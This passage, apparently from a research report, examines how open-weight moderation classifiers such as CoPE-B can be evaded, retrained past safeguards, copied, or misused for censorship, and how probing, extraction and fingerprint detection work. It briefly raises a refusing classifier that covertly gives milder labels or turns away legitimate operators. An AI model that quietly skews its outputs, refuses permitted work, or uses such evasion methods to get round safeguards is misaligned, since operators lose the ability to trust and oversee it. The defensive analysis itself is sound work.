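An operator can also build a private system on top of the public model. A mid-sized social network might download CoPE-B, fine-tune it on posts its own reviewers have labelled, keep its thresholds secret, add a second classifier and send uncertain posts to human reviewers. A spammer with the original CoPE-B would then have a model related to the filter rather than an exact copy of it.

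Suppose the spammer has practised on the public model until it misses 80% of the spammer's messages, and the network's private classifier misses 30% of them. The network blocks a message if either classifier flags it, so a message gets through only if both miss it. If the two fail independently, this happens for

0.8 × 0.3 = 24%

of messages. If the public model also misses every message that the private one misses, the figure is 30%, and the public model adds nothing against this spammer. It remains useful against people who have not practised on it.

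The second classifier also wrongly flags some permitted posts. If each classifier wrongly flags 1% of permitted posts, independently of the other, then blocking every post that either one flags would block about 2% of permitted posts. On the network in the earlier example, the number wrongly blocked would rise from 9,990 to about 19,900 a day. Blocking only posts that both classifiers flag would block fewer permitted posts but let more violations through.

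The private classifier should therefore differ in kind from the public one. Górski and colleagues averaged the scores of two closely related versions of their model and gained nothing on four outside benchmarks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) paired a separate classifier with a probe of a chatbot's internal state. On attempts to get past the safeguards, the pair's errors were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, and the pair stopped more attacks than either part alone. An operator with open weights could train a private probe on CoPE-B's internal state in the same way, but would need to check the probe's threshold after every update.

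Human reviewers can often understand a disguised message that fools a model, since its intended audience has to understand it too. But if both classifiers score the message as clearly permitted, reviewers will see it only if a user reports it or the operator also has them check a random sample of unflagged posts.

Fine-tuning and human review require labelled posts and staff. A ministry that censors with CoPE-B has the resources for both, and its private layers would make it less useful for dissidents to practise evasion on the public model. A volunteer forum may have to run the model as downloaded, so open weights help attackers most against the operators that open release is supposed to help. Even the forum, though, has the resources to use input clean-up and random marks.

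### A closed system for comparison

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude chatbot, show what a developer can achieve with private weights. To build them, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, in this case about chemical weapons. A language model wrote example prompts and answers for each kind. The team then translated and reworded the examples, added automatically generated attacks and trained classifiers on the result.

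In automated tests, the chatbot refused more than 95% of attempts to get forbidden information with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. With the classifiers, the refusal rate for real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system needed 23.7% more computing.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the system's computation to about a fortieth of what a single classifier reading every exchange would need. A probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides the outcome. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. None got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

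These results are much better than those of the open guardrails that Bassani and Sanchez tested, but the comparison is not fair. Anthropic's testers saw only the system's responses, and every attempt went through Anthropic's servers. Someone with the weights could make the same 198,000 attempts privately and use much more efficient methods. Anthropic's system also has a narrower task. Requests for help with weapons are rare and usually quite different from ordinary conversation, whereas a classifier enforcing a forum's harassment rule constantly has to separate insults from banter.

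An open developer can still copy most of the method, since Anthropic has published it. The copy may not be as robust as the original was in tests, because nobody has tested these classifiers against an attacker who has the weights.

### Which secrets a platform can justify

Sharma and colleagues leave some details out of their paper to protect the system. A platform with public rules has less freedom to do this, because people need to know a rule to follow it, and an author can't contest a removal without knowing which rule the platform applied. The table compares four things a platform might keep secret. Its replacement times are rough estimates.

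| Secret | Time to replace it after a leak | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| The random mark around a post | None, since each post has its own | Nothing |
| Thresholds | Minutes | Knowledge of how sure the classifier must be before a post disappears |
| A fine-tuned or second classifier | Days or weeks | The chance to test the whole system from outside |
| The policy | As long as it takes to change the rules | Knowledge of what is forbidden |

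The policy is the worst of these to keep secret, because it is hard to replace and hiding it does the most harm to people who want to comply. Publishing it does help spammers find gaps, but a post that exploits a gap is allowed under the rules as written, and the platform can close the gap by openly changing the rule.

A platform can publish its policy and keep its thresholds private. A spammer with the weights can calculate the public model's score for a message but doesn't know what score is low enough, so has to aim lower than otherwise necessary. This protection is modest and temporary because anyone who watches which posts stay up gradually learns roughly where the thresholds are, although the platform can move them at any time.

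The threshold still affects users, because under the same published policy, a platform that deletes everything scored above 0.5 will remove far more permitted posts than one that deletes above 0.95. A platform that keeps its threshold private could make up for this by publishing how many posts it removes and how many removals its reviewers reverse on appeal. Users would learn more about their risk of wrongful removal from these figures than from the threshold, and spammers would learn less.

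A private second classifier needs more justification because it could enforce a rule that isn't in the published policy. A social network might say the classifier only catches disguised spam while also using it to suppress posts about a strike at its own offices. Naming a published rule in every removal notice would make this harder, but networks usually send no notice when they show a post to fewer people instead of removing it.

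## Limiting what a released classifier can be used for

A licence can forbid surveillance, but the weights work equally well for someone who ignores the licence. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to build models that perform poorly at an unwanted task even when the operator has a full copy. A developer can also limit use earlier, by choosing who gets the weights.

### Training a model to fail outside its permitted use

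Developers usually want a model to work on as many kinds of input as possible. Non-transferable learning aims for low error on authorised inputs and high error everywhere else. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, introduced it mainly to protect companies' intellectual property. In its simplest form, training minimises

loss on authorised inputs − min(β, α × loss on other inputs)

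The second term rewards the model for being wrong on the other inputs. Without the cap β, training could keep improving the total by raising the loss on those inputs while neglecting the authorised ones. Wang and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 1, so the reward stops growing once the loss on other inputs reaches 10.

The full version also trains the network to represent the two kinds of input differently in its inner layers. Otherwise, training might change only the final layers, which anyone with a few labelled examples could easily repair.

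The team tested the method on images. A model trained normally on handwritten digits with varied backgrounds also classified plain digits with 97.0% accuracy. Non-transferable learning cut this to 11.7%, close to chance, while lowering accuracy on the authorised digits by only two points. Another version used a faint pattern added to each image as a key. One model correctly classified 98.5% of authorised digits with the pattern and 13.0% of everything else. For an open classifier, such a key would have the weakness of a shared password, because every legitimate user needs it and any of them could publish it.

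This is difficult to apply to moderation. Wang and colleagues' image sets differ visibly in style, but posts that break a forum's rule against insulting members may use much the same words as posts that break a ministry's rule against insulting officials.

### Making retraining expensive

Someone with the weights can also retrain the model. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, tried to make retraining for a harmful task so costly that a misuser might as well start with an untrained network. One of their examples of misuse is a government that adapts a language model to identify dissidents. Their training minimises

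loss on the wanted task − average loss on the unwanted task after simulated retraining

and works roughly like this:

1. The developer retrains a copy of the model on the unwanted task, as a misuser would.
2. The developer measures how well the copy now does that task.
3. The developer adjusts the original weights so that the next retrained copy will do worse, while the original keeps doing the wanted task well.
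4. The cycle repeats many thousands of times.

If this works, the released weights are at a point from which ordinary training leads to a poor solution.

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to recognise a person's profession but not their gender, and replaced all pronouns with "they". Even with the best of 50 retraining settings tried, the protected model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a network trained from scratch on the same examples. A simpler method, which removed gender information without simulating retraining, had no apparent effect.

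In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to larger image models. After 20 passes through the training data, an unprotected model reached about 85% accuracy on the blocked images and a model trained from scratch reached 62.7%. The protected model reached at most 15.2%. A model protected only by non-transferable learning reached 84% to 87% when the team retrained all of it, so retraining had removed the protection.

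SOPHON can block either one labelled task or every classification task on a given kind of data. Blocking every task on political posts would stop a moderation classifier from detecting threats against opposition politicians. To block only the search for critics, the developer would have to assemble a large labelled collection of criticism, which a censor could use as training data.

### How long the limits last

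Deng and colleagues themselves got the protected model to 75.6% and 78.8% by using two other standard training algorithms and 30 more passes. This was 10 to 13 points better than training from scratch, for about ten times the effort. The extra effort might deter a hobbyist but would hardly deter a government, since retraining a small classifier takes little compute.

*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) compared five methods under the same conditions. The attackers had the model's weights and a tenth of the training data for either the blocked or the authorised pictures. The table shows accuracy on the blocked pictures under the most successful attack of each kind. An ordinary model trained only on the authorised pictures scored 65.7%.

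| Method | Before any attack | Attacker has blocked pictures | Attacker has only authorised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original non-transferable learning | 9.9% | 37.8% | 44.3% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 15.9% | 61.0% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 53.3% | 63.7% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 72.9% | 60.1% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 58.4% | 60.6% |

CUTI-domain looks strong against the attack in the third column but weak against the one in the fourth, so a developer who tested only the more obvious third-column attack would have overestimated its protection. The fourth-column attack recovered between 62% and 96% of the accuracy that the limits had removed, without using any examples of the blocked task. SOPHON damaged the permitted task more here than in its developers' own tests, with 69.5% accuracy on authorised pictures compared with 88.2% for the ordinary model.

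Similar claims about language models have also failed to hold up. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method called TAR as the first to withstand rigorous attacks by its own developers. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), later researchers overturned the conclusions about TAR and a similar method, RepNoise, by repeating the attacks with different random seeds, data or training settings. The 2026 paper stresses that the attacker alone decides how long to retrain. A test therefore measures resistance only to attackers who retrain no longer than the test did.

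Leaving harmful material out of training seems more promising, since a model can't easily recover what it never learned. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that missing information does not guarantee anything about how quickly a model can learn. The paper describes using few resources to give an ordinary model the same apparent resistance as a safety-trained one, by changing only how the weights represented the ordinary model.

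Results have also been hard to compare because researchers chose different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced the first common benchmark, with 21 open language models and nine attacks. Developers rarely run such tests before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model with known published results from deliberate harmful retraining before its release.

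Content classifiers are an especially hard case. A safeguard against weapons can try to keep specialised knowledge out of a model, but finding criticism of a president takes the same reading ability as finding insults to a forum member. With a policy-following classifier, the misuser doesn't even have to retrain, because writing a new policy is enough. There is also the question of substitutes:

cost of misuse = min(retraining the protected classifier, adapting an unprotected model, training from scratch)

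Gemma keeps the second of these costs low. Until that changes, raising the first does very little.

### A classifier that declines some policies

A developer could train a policy-following classifier to decline repressive policies by giving a third answer besides 0 and 1. This conflicts with how CoPE is trained. Its training rewards the model for following any clear policy and, according to Chakrabarti and colleagues, prevents it from absorbing "any coherent set of values".

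To add refusals, the CoPE team would need to train the model on policies it should decline to apply, whatever the post says. The model would then learn to assess policies as well as apply them. It might also start to object to unusual but legitimate policies, for example by giving milder labels under them. That would be worse than an open refusal, because the operator might never notice.

A separate model could check the policy first, without any change to CoPE's training, but the operator of a downloaded copy can remove that check. Henderson and colleagues describe this happening to the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose safety filter users could switch off by deleting a few lines of code. A refusal trained into the weights is harder to remove, but retraining has repeatedly undone safeguards of this kind.

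Mistaken refusals could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 operators have a repressive policy, and the classifier declines 80% of repressive policies and 2% of legitimate ones. It would turn away 8 repressive operators and about 20 legitimate ones. All of them could reword their policies and try again, and a ministry has more staff for that than a forum does. An evaluation of refusals should therefore include many legitimate policies about politics, as well as repressive ones and reworded versions of both.

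### Four policies

A released classifier could decline every policy about political speech (the topic rule) or only policies against criticism of people in power (the target rule). The table applies both rules to four policies, assuming the classifier follows each rule perfectly.

| Policy | Topic rule | Target rule | What the policy text can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove criticism of the president | Declines | Declines | Whether the operator is a government or a fan club |
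| Remove all party politics from a gardening forum | Declines | Applies the policy | Whether there is a gardening forum |
| Remove campaign messages during a legal election silence | Declines | Applies the policy | The date, and whose posts the operator checks |
| Label attacks on dissidents for a human rights group | Declines | Applies the policy | Who receives the labels |

The topic rule is too broad because it stops the gardeners from keeping politics out of their forum and the human rights group from documenting threats. The target rule does what most people would probably want in all four cases, at least if everyone is honest about their purpose.

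The rule can allow harmful uses and block legitimate ones. A ministry could copy the gardening forum's policy and run it on a national messaging service, where it would remove the opposition's posts along with everyone else's. The rule would also block a newspaper archive that wanted to collect criticism of the president. The word "remove" in a policy makes no difference, because the operator's software can save a flagged post as easily as delete it.

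The election case is harder still. Some countries ban campaigning just before a vote, and enforcing a short, even-handed ban is quite different from suppressing debate. But an operator could leave the policy running for a year. It could also check only the opposition's accounts, in which case only one side would lose its posts even though every label was correct under a neutral policy.

The human rights group's policy could produce the most dangerous output if misused, even though the policy looks the most benign. The classifier may need a list of dissidents' names to recognise attacks on them, and the flagged posts show who is under attack and by whom. A security service would find both the list and the posts useful. A stricter refusal rule that required policies to treat all political sides equally would block this policy but allow the ministry's copy of the gardening policy.

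A classifier can determine from a policy's text what the policy covers, whom it protects and whether it treats opposing sides alike, but not who is running the classifier, whose posts it is checking, how long it will be used or what happens after it flags a post. The operator can add these details, but Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that context taken from a user's own request is easy to fabricate.

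A refusal rule would still stop some people who state their purpose openly. A local official who asks for all criticism of the mayor might reconsider after a refusal, or at least have to explain the request to a colleague. This modest benefit has to be weighed against turning away gardeners and archivists with legitimate requests.

### Checking the user

Wybitul proposes relying on verified credentials instead of what users say about themselves. The system would assign each of a chatbot's answers to a risk category and check whether the user has the credentials for that category. Most answers would need none. For high-risk subjects such as advanced bioengineering, the user would need an email address from a recognised organisation and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. The proposal is conceptual, and its risk categories and verification methods are still open questions.

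Working at a research laboratory is decent evidence of a legitimate purpose in virology, but institutional affiliation can be misleading when the risk is censorship. A ministry that wants to censor can easily prove its identity, whereas exiled activists who record threats may have no registered organisation and good reasons to stay anonymous. Wybitul acknowledges that verification could harm privacy and make access unequal. The provider would also have to make a political judgement about which genuine institutions to refuse.

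A provider can check each request only while it runs the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that access rules and input and output filters cannot constrain someone who has the weights. The main release options therefore differ mostly in what the developer can still do after discovering misuse.

| Release | What the developer can check first | What it can do about misuse | Who may lose access |
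|---|---|---|---|
| Full download | Nothing | Warn the public | People without suitable hardware |
| Gated download | A name and a stated purpose | Refuse later versions | People who won't give their details |
| Download for verified users | Identity and affiliation | Refuse later versions | Informal and anonymous groups |
| Hosted access | Any of the above, plus the policies and posts that users send | Close the account | Operators who can't share members' messages |

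Restricting who can download a model works only until someone leaks the weights. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved applicants, but the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Henderson and colleagues recount. If each of 1,000 approved users had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking a model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

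Hosting avoids this problem, but somebody has to pay for the machines and watch for abuse. That rules it out for many university groups and volunteer projects.

A developer can also combine these choices in stages. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should open advanced general models only after showing that they can manage the risks. For a classifier, the first stage could be a hosted trial in which the developer sees what policies people submit and tests the model on political speech. The developer could then publish the weights if the results were reassuring. The trial would reveal little about a careful censor, who could wait until the weights were public. Özcan and colleagues also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to open.

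### Zentropi's split release

Zentropi combines three of these arrangements: a full download for CoPE-B's text version, a gated download for the version that also handles images and video, and a hosted service with a free tier. According to the gated version's model card, *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, Zentropi asks for contact details and an intended use, and requires a commercial licence.

Zentropi gates access to the model for business reasons. It asks about intended use so that it can "route" the request, and the model card gives no safety reason for the restriction. The card does list surveillance among "prohibited and discouraged uses", but the same list includes uses that go beyond the model's technical limits.

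As a safety measure, the split between gated and open versions would withhold very little text capability. The gated version averages an F1 of 0.82 on Zentropi's text test, against 0.81 for the open one. It makes about 20 wrong flags for every 100 correct ones, compared with 35 for the open version, but misses 16% of violations instead of 10%. Someone who wanted to search photographs of protests would lose more without the gated version, though the underlying model, Gemma 4, can also read images and is free to download. It is unknown how much worse Gemma would be than the gated version at this task, because Zentropi knows of no standard benchmark for classifying images under a custom policy.

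Zentropi could turn its commercial gate into a safety check fairly easily, because it already asks applicants what they plan to do. It would need staff to investigate the answers, and it would have to be willing to turn away paying customers. An independent reviewer would have less reason to be lenient, but would add cost and delay for the small platforms Zentropi wants to reach.

### Why child-abuse classifiers are different

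Restricted access makes more sense for classifiers that detect child sexual abuse material, partly because good ones are hard to replace. A private copy could also help offenders practise evading detection or generate new material.

OpenAI gives access to its hosted classifier only to organisations that can review and report flagged images. None of the four policies above could establish what will happen after an image is flagged.

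OpenAI can set such a condition because people broadly agree on what should happen after a correct flag. There is no such agreement for political speech, so a developer who wanted to attach a similar condition to CoPE would first have to decide what an operator may do to the author of a flagged post, and then find a way to check that the operator does no more.

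## Detecting misuse of a released classifier

Suppose Zentropi hears that a ministry is using CoPE-B to remove criticism of the government. To confirm the rumour, the company would have to show that the ministry's system contains CoPE-B and that the ministry is using the system to do harm. If the ministry used Zentropi's hosted service, the company could also check the requests for suspicious patterns. The result of one of these three checks doesn't settle the next.

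| Question | Who can investigate | What a yes leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is someone probing a hosted classifier? | The host | Whether the person is an attacker or a policy writer trying out a draft |
| Is a known classifier inside another system? | Anyone who can get answers from the system | Whether the operator is a forum or a censor |
| Is someone using the system for harm? | Researchers, journalists and the people affected | Whether the system contains that classifier at all |

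### Spotting a prober

Someone who wants to get a message past a hosted classifier usually has to try many versions of it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector around this pattern for image classifiers:

1. A neural network converts each picture into a short list of numbers, so that similar-looking pictures get similar lists.
2. The service compares the new list with those of earlier pictures from the same account and averages the distances to the closest few.
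3. If the average falls below a threshold, the service treats the account as an attacker's and can close it.

The team set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. At that rate, a service with 1,000,000 requests a day would get about 1,000 false alarms a day.

The classifier's confidence can also help detect misuse. An attacker looking for the smallest edit that changes an item's label ends up sending items close to the decision boundary, where the two most likely labels have almost equal probability. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes an earlier detector that flags accounts with many such queries.

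Near-identical queries can also be innocent. Lee and colleagues give the example of frames from a security camera, which their detector distinguishes from attacks by checking how the scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to the last answer, so successive scores are related, whereas the scores of camera frames should vary independently. The detector caught every attack in their tests, with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier method.

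Like a security camera, a social network can send its classifier thousands of near-identical inputs without attacking it, for example when a joke or an advertisement spreads. A forum moderator drafting a policy is even harder to tell from an attacker, because the moderator repeatedly edits a borderline post and checks the classifier's answer. The resulting queries are similar, score near the boundary and each depend on the last answer, so Lee and colleagues' extra check might not help. A host could reduce this problem by giving policy writers a separate test mode and by contacting customers before closing their accounts.

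*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that scores content from 0 to 100 so that operators can choose how strict to be. The paper warns that people could use the classifier for censorship or probe its boundaries to evade it. It recommends limiting the rate of queries, monitoring for systematic probing and having people oversee borderline cases.

A rate limit has to be quite low to hinder attackers. Good attacks on short texts in the BODEGA benchmark needed roughly 50 to 100 attempts each, so a limit of 1,000 queries a day would still let an attacker work on 10 to 20 messages a day. Even that limit would be too low for a network that needs to check a million posts.

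Rate limits and monitoring do little to prevent censorship, because the censor often operates the classifier. A ministry running its own copy would limit and monitor other people's queries, and its human reviewers would apply the ministry's rules.

### Copying a classifier through its answers

Someone can also send a hosted classifier thousands of varied items and train a substitute on the outputs. Nobody needs to do this to the text version of CoPE-B, which anyone can download. But a platform's private second classifier is much less useful against evasion if a spammer can build a good copy of it.

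Copying a classifier is harder to spot than probing it because the queries can be ordinary sentences with little in common. *PRADA* (2018), an early detector, measures the distances between one client's queries and raises an alarm when their distribution looks abnormal. Its threshold was set during a training period so that harmless traffic raised no alarms.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare whole batches of text queries instead. A language model converts each query into a list of numbers, and the detector calculates

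difference = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within an ordinary batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are nearly equal and the difference is close to 0. If the averages are 0.5 within each batch but 0.4 between them, the difference is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. The host sets its alarm threshold by comparing many pairs of ordinary batches, so it doesn't need examples of attacks.

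The team tested this on batches of 1,500 queries and adapted several older detectors to the same task. The table shows the share of batches that raised an alarm.

| Detector | Ordinary batches | 5% attack queries | 10% attack queries | All attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' method | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

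PRADA in its original form did much worse, raising alarms on 51.6% of ordinary users' query streams and only 49.0% of attackers', so its alarms are useless for this kind of traffic. PRADA was designed for image classifiers, so a low false alarm rate in one setting is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

The new detector also depends on a record of ordinary traffic that is free of attack queries. When attack queries made up 5% of that record, its false alarm rate rose to 62.7%. An alarm means only that the traffic is unusual, so a medical forum that has just joined a service used mostly by gaming sites could also trigger one.

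### The privacy cost of keeping queries

These detectors need a record of past queries. For a moderation service, those queries are posts, and sometimes private messages, written by people who may not know that the host exists.

Chen and colleagues warn that keeping queries longer than necessary creates privacy risks. Their detector stores only a short list of numbers computed from each query, and only for a limited time. A casual reader of the record cannot see the pictures, but the record is not anonymous. Anyone with the record and the encoding network could take a known protest leaflet, compute its list and find out which accounts had submitted it.

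Keeping fewer queries makes attacks harder to detect. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, when 5% of a batch's queries were attacks, the detector caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of batches of 100. A forum with 1,000 posts a day would need 36 hours to fill the larger batch.

A host that wants to prevent censorship has reason to be cautious about logging political posts. A log of these posts, with their authors and the classifier's answers, is very close to the list of critics that a repressive government would want, and a court could order the host to hand it over. Customers' policies are less sensitive than posts and often reveal more about the customer's purpose. A sensible compromise is to keep the policies for months, delete the posts after a few days and never store authors' names, although a patient attacker could then spread queries over a longer period to avoid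 detection.

### After the download

A maintainer gets none of this information about a downloaded model. The operator runs the classifier on their own machine, which doesn't need an internet connection. Chen and colleagues say that their kind of defence is not feasible once an attacker has the weights, because the defender can't see what the attacker computes offline.

On its page for *CoPE-A*, the first version of CoPE, Zentropi asks people to share their contact details before downloading and prohibits surveillance. The page also has the notice "Downloads are not tracked for this model." Even a complete list of downloaders would leave out anyone who got a copy from a friend, and would not show what anyone did with the model.

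The maintainer can still learn about some uses of the classifier from public traces, such as bug reports, modified versions on Hugging Face and company documentation that mentions the model. These traces mostly come from people who have no reason to hide their use. To find hidden uses, the maintainer has to recognise the classifier from the behaviour of someone else's system.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

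A natural fingerprint is a pattern of answers that results from ordinary training. Competent models give the same correct answers but tend to make different mistakes, so mistakes make better fingerprints. In *Queries, Representation & Detection*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) therefore took images that a classifier gets wrong and checked whether a suspect model makes the same mistakes. This simple method did about as well as much more complicated ones.

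*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies a similar idea to general language models. It uses multiple-choice questions on which the original model consistently picks a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely picks. In one comparison using 40 random questions, a model derived from the original gave the same answer as the original on 32, and an unrelated model did so on 21. With 40 questions chosen by this method, the derived model matched the original on 39 and the unrelated model on 10.

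To embed a fingerprint, the maintainer trains the model before release to give an unusual answer to a secret input. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) also describes fingerprints based on watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a model's writing that only the maintainer knows how to detect.

Text watermarks don't suit CoPE, because its one-character output is too short to carry one. The reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard writes is long enough, but outsiders rarely see the reasoning behind a deletion.

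An embedded fingerprint could work with one-character answers. Zentropi could train a future version to give planned labels to 20 secret posts. An unrelated classifier with an even chance of matching each label would match all 20 about once in a million tries. But any planned label that is wrong under the policy is a deliberate error, and if the list leaked, attackers would know which posts the classifier misjudges. Zentropi would also have to keep part of its training data secret, and copies already downloaded would remain unmarked.

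### What survives changes to a model

Before using a model, operators often fine-tune it on their own labels, quantise it (store the weights less precisely to save memory) or merge its weights with another model's. A fingerprint is useful only if it still identifies the model after these changes.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 56 public models, including some that had been fine-tuned, quantised, merged or trained on another model's answers. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, their method identified 87.8% of the related pairs. In a separate test that varied instructions and settings, it identified 93.5%.

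Embedded fingerprints vary more in how well they survive changes to the model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints survived quantisation and that most models kept them after fine-tuning. *DNF* (2026) compared several methods and found that two rounds of fine-tuning reduced the success rate of the HashChain fingerprint to 0% but left the IF fingerprint at 100%. Fingerprints triggered by rarer inputs also tended to survive model merging better.

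In tests on image classifiers with 100 queries and a 5% false positive rate, Godinot and colleagues' method detected every quantised or fine-tuned copy, but only 46% of substitutes trained only on the original's labels. Someone who copies a hosted classifier slowly enough to avoid the query monitor may therefore also escape the fingerprint test. Godinot and colleagues stress that fingerprinting offers no theoretical guarantee about its false alarm rate, so all of these figures depend on which models the researchers tested.

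They also come from tests in which nobody was trying to hide the model's origin. Nasery and colleagues tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a host that was trying to evade them. The host defeated eight completely and the other two on 94% and 65% of checks, while keeping the models useful. Fingerprinting is therefore much more likely to catch operators who don't try to evade it than those who do.

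Fingerprinting has worked at least once in practice. In 2024, outsiders used it to show that Llama3-V, a public model, was an uncredited derivative of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, and Llama3-V's developers withdrew it. Llama3-V was available for anyone to test, unlike a ministry's internal systems.

False positives become a serious problem when a maintainer tests many systems. Suppose Zentropi tested 10,000 systems, 20 of which contained CoPE-B, using a method as accurate as the one from Zhang and colleagues. Zentropi would find about 18 of the 20 and wrongly accuse about 100 other operators. Zhang and colleagues say their score should not be the only basis for attribution or enforcement.

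### A provenance test with 200 posts

Matching outputs are weak evidence that one model was derived from another unless we know how often unrelated models match. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measures this with control models, which are similar in purpose but independently developed. The test sends the same prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and the controls, and declares a link only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the declared links were real, and the test found 80% to 90% of the real links.

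The same reasoning applies to classifiers. Suppose Zentropi suspects that another company's moderation service runs on CoPE-B. Zentropi compares the service's answers with CoPE-B's on 200 borderline posts under the same policy. Unrelated classifiers match CoPE-B on 60% of these posts, and the service matches on 80%.

expected matches by chance = 200 × 0.6 = 120

standard deviation = √(200 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 7

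The suspect produced 40 more matches than expected, a difference of almost six standard deviations. An unrelated classifier would match this often less than once in 100 million tests, so the result is strong evidence of a link.

This calculation assumes that all unrelated classifiers have the same 60% matching rate. If their rates typically differ from 60% by about 5 percentage points, the standard deviation rises to about 12. The suspect is then 3.3 standard deviations above the expected number, a level an unrelated classifier would reach about once in 2,000 tests. This is still good evidence, but it shows why Zentropi would need several varied controls.

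### How the same result can mislead

A shared base model weakens the evidence much more. CoPE-B is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 4, and other developers build on Gemma models too. Hugging Face lists 229 models fine-tuned from the base of CoPE's first version alone. Suppose classifiers with the same base as CoPE-B match it on 75% of the posts. They would average 150 matches with a standard deviation of 6, and among 229 such classifiers, more than a dozen would reach 160 by luck.

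If a true descendant matches on 80% of the posts, then 160 matches are about 90 million times as likely from a descendant as from an unrelated classifier, but only four times as likely as from a classifier that merely shares the base model. Zentropi would therefore need to include other Gemma-based classifiers among its controls and choose posts on which CoPE-B differs from them.

CoPE-B's answers also depend on the policy, which Zentropi has to guess if the service keeps it secret. If a wrong guess affects half the posts, and agreement on those falls to 50% for every classifier, a true descendant would match on about 130 posts and an unrelated classifier on 110. The expected gap would shrink from 40 to 20. A worse guess could make a real copy look unrelated. This is less of a problem for Llama Guard, provided the operator has kept Meta's default categories.

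The test works least well on a social network, where outsiders see only which posts disappear. Borderline posts are the most useful for telling classifiers apart, but a network that sends uncertain posts to reviewers would delete almost none of them without a human decision. Zentropi would then mostly be measuring the reviewers' decisions. Hash lists, keyword filters and user reports also lead to removals, which would further confuse the results.

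Chatbots pose a similar problem, since a refusal that seems to come from a guardrail may come from another part of the system. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) studies how much credit a guardrail deserves. The researchers ran two text-only guardrails themselves, so they could show that neither received the test images. They do not claim the same for outside services that they cannot inspect.

Outsiders can sometimes identify a chatbot's guardrail under favorable conditions. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) describes how to tell which of four known guardrails a chatbot system uses from its responses alone. It does not cover rule-based filters, and it calls identifying a fully closed guardrail a harder problem.

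### When the suspect's weights are available

Access to the suspect's weights allows much stronger tests, because these tests don't depend on the policy or the threshold. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the units in a network's hidden layers have no natural order. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's behavior.

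Two independently trained models should therefore be no more alike in their original order than after a random reshuffling of one of them. The simplest version of the test reshuffles one model many times and calculates

p = (1 + number of reshuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (1 + number of reshuffled copies)

If none of 99 reshuffled copies is as similar as the original, p is 1/100, meaning independent models would give such a result only 1% of the time. The team also developed faster tests that can produce far smaller p-values.

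These tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models. One of the models was a copy of Llama 2 that its developers had trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The team designed another test to detect copies whose operators disguise the weights. It worked against the disguises the team tried, but it does not give an exact p-value.

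These tests treat two models as related if they descend from a common ancestor. CoPE-B and another classifier built on Gemma 4 would therefore test as related even if neither developer had seen the other's work. A substitute trained only on CoPE-B's answers, starting from random weights, would test as independent.

The larger obstacle is getting the weights. They could come from a leak or from an app that runs the classifier on the user's phone, but an operator who is hiding misuse won't supply them.

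### Studying censorship from outside

Proof that a ministry runs CoPE-B would not show that it censors anyone, because it might be using the classifier to filter abuse from the comments on its website. Nikolić and colleagues mention a case in which someone reportedly used Llama 3.1 for military operations in breach of its licence. The evidence of harmful use in that case came from a press report, not a provenance test.

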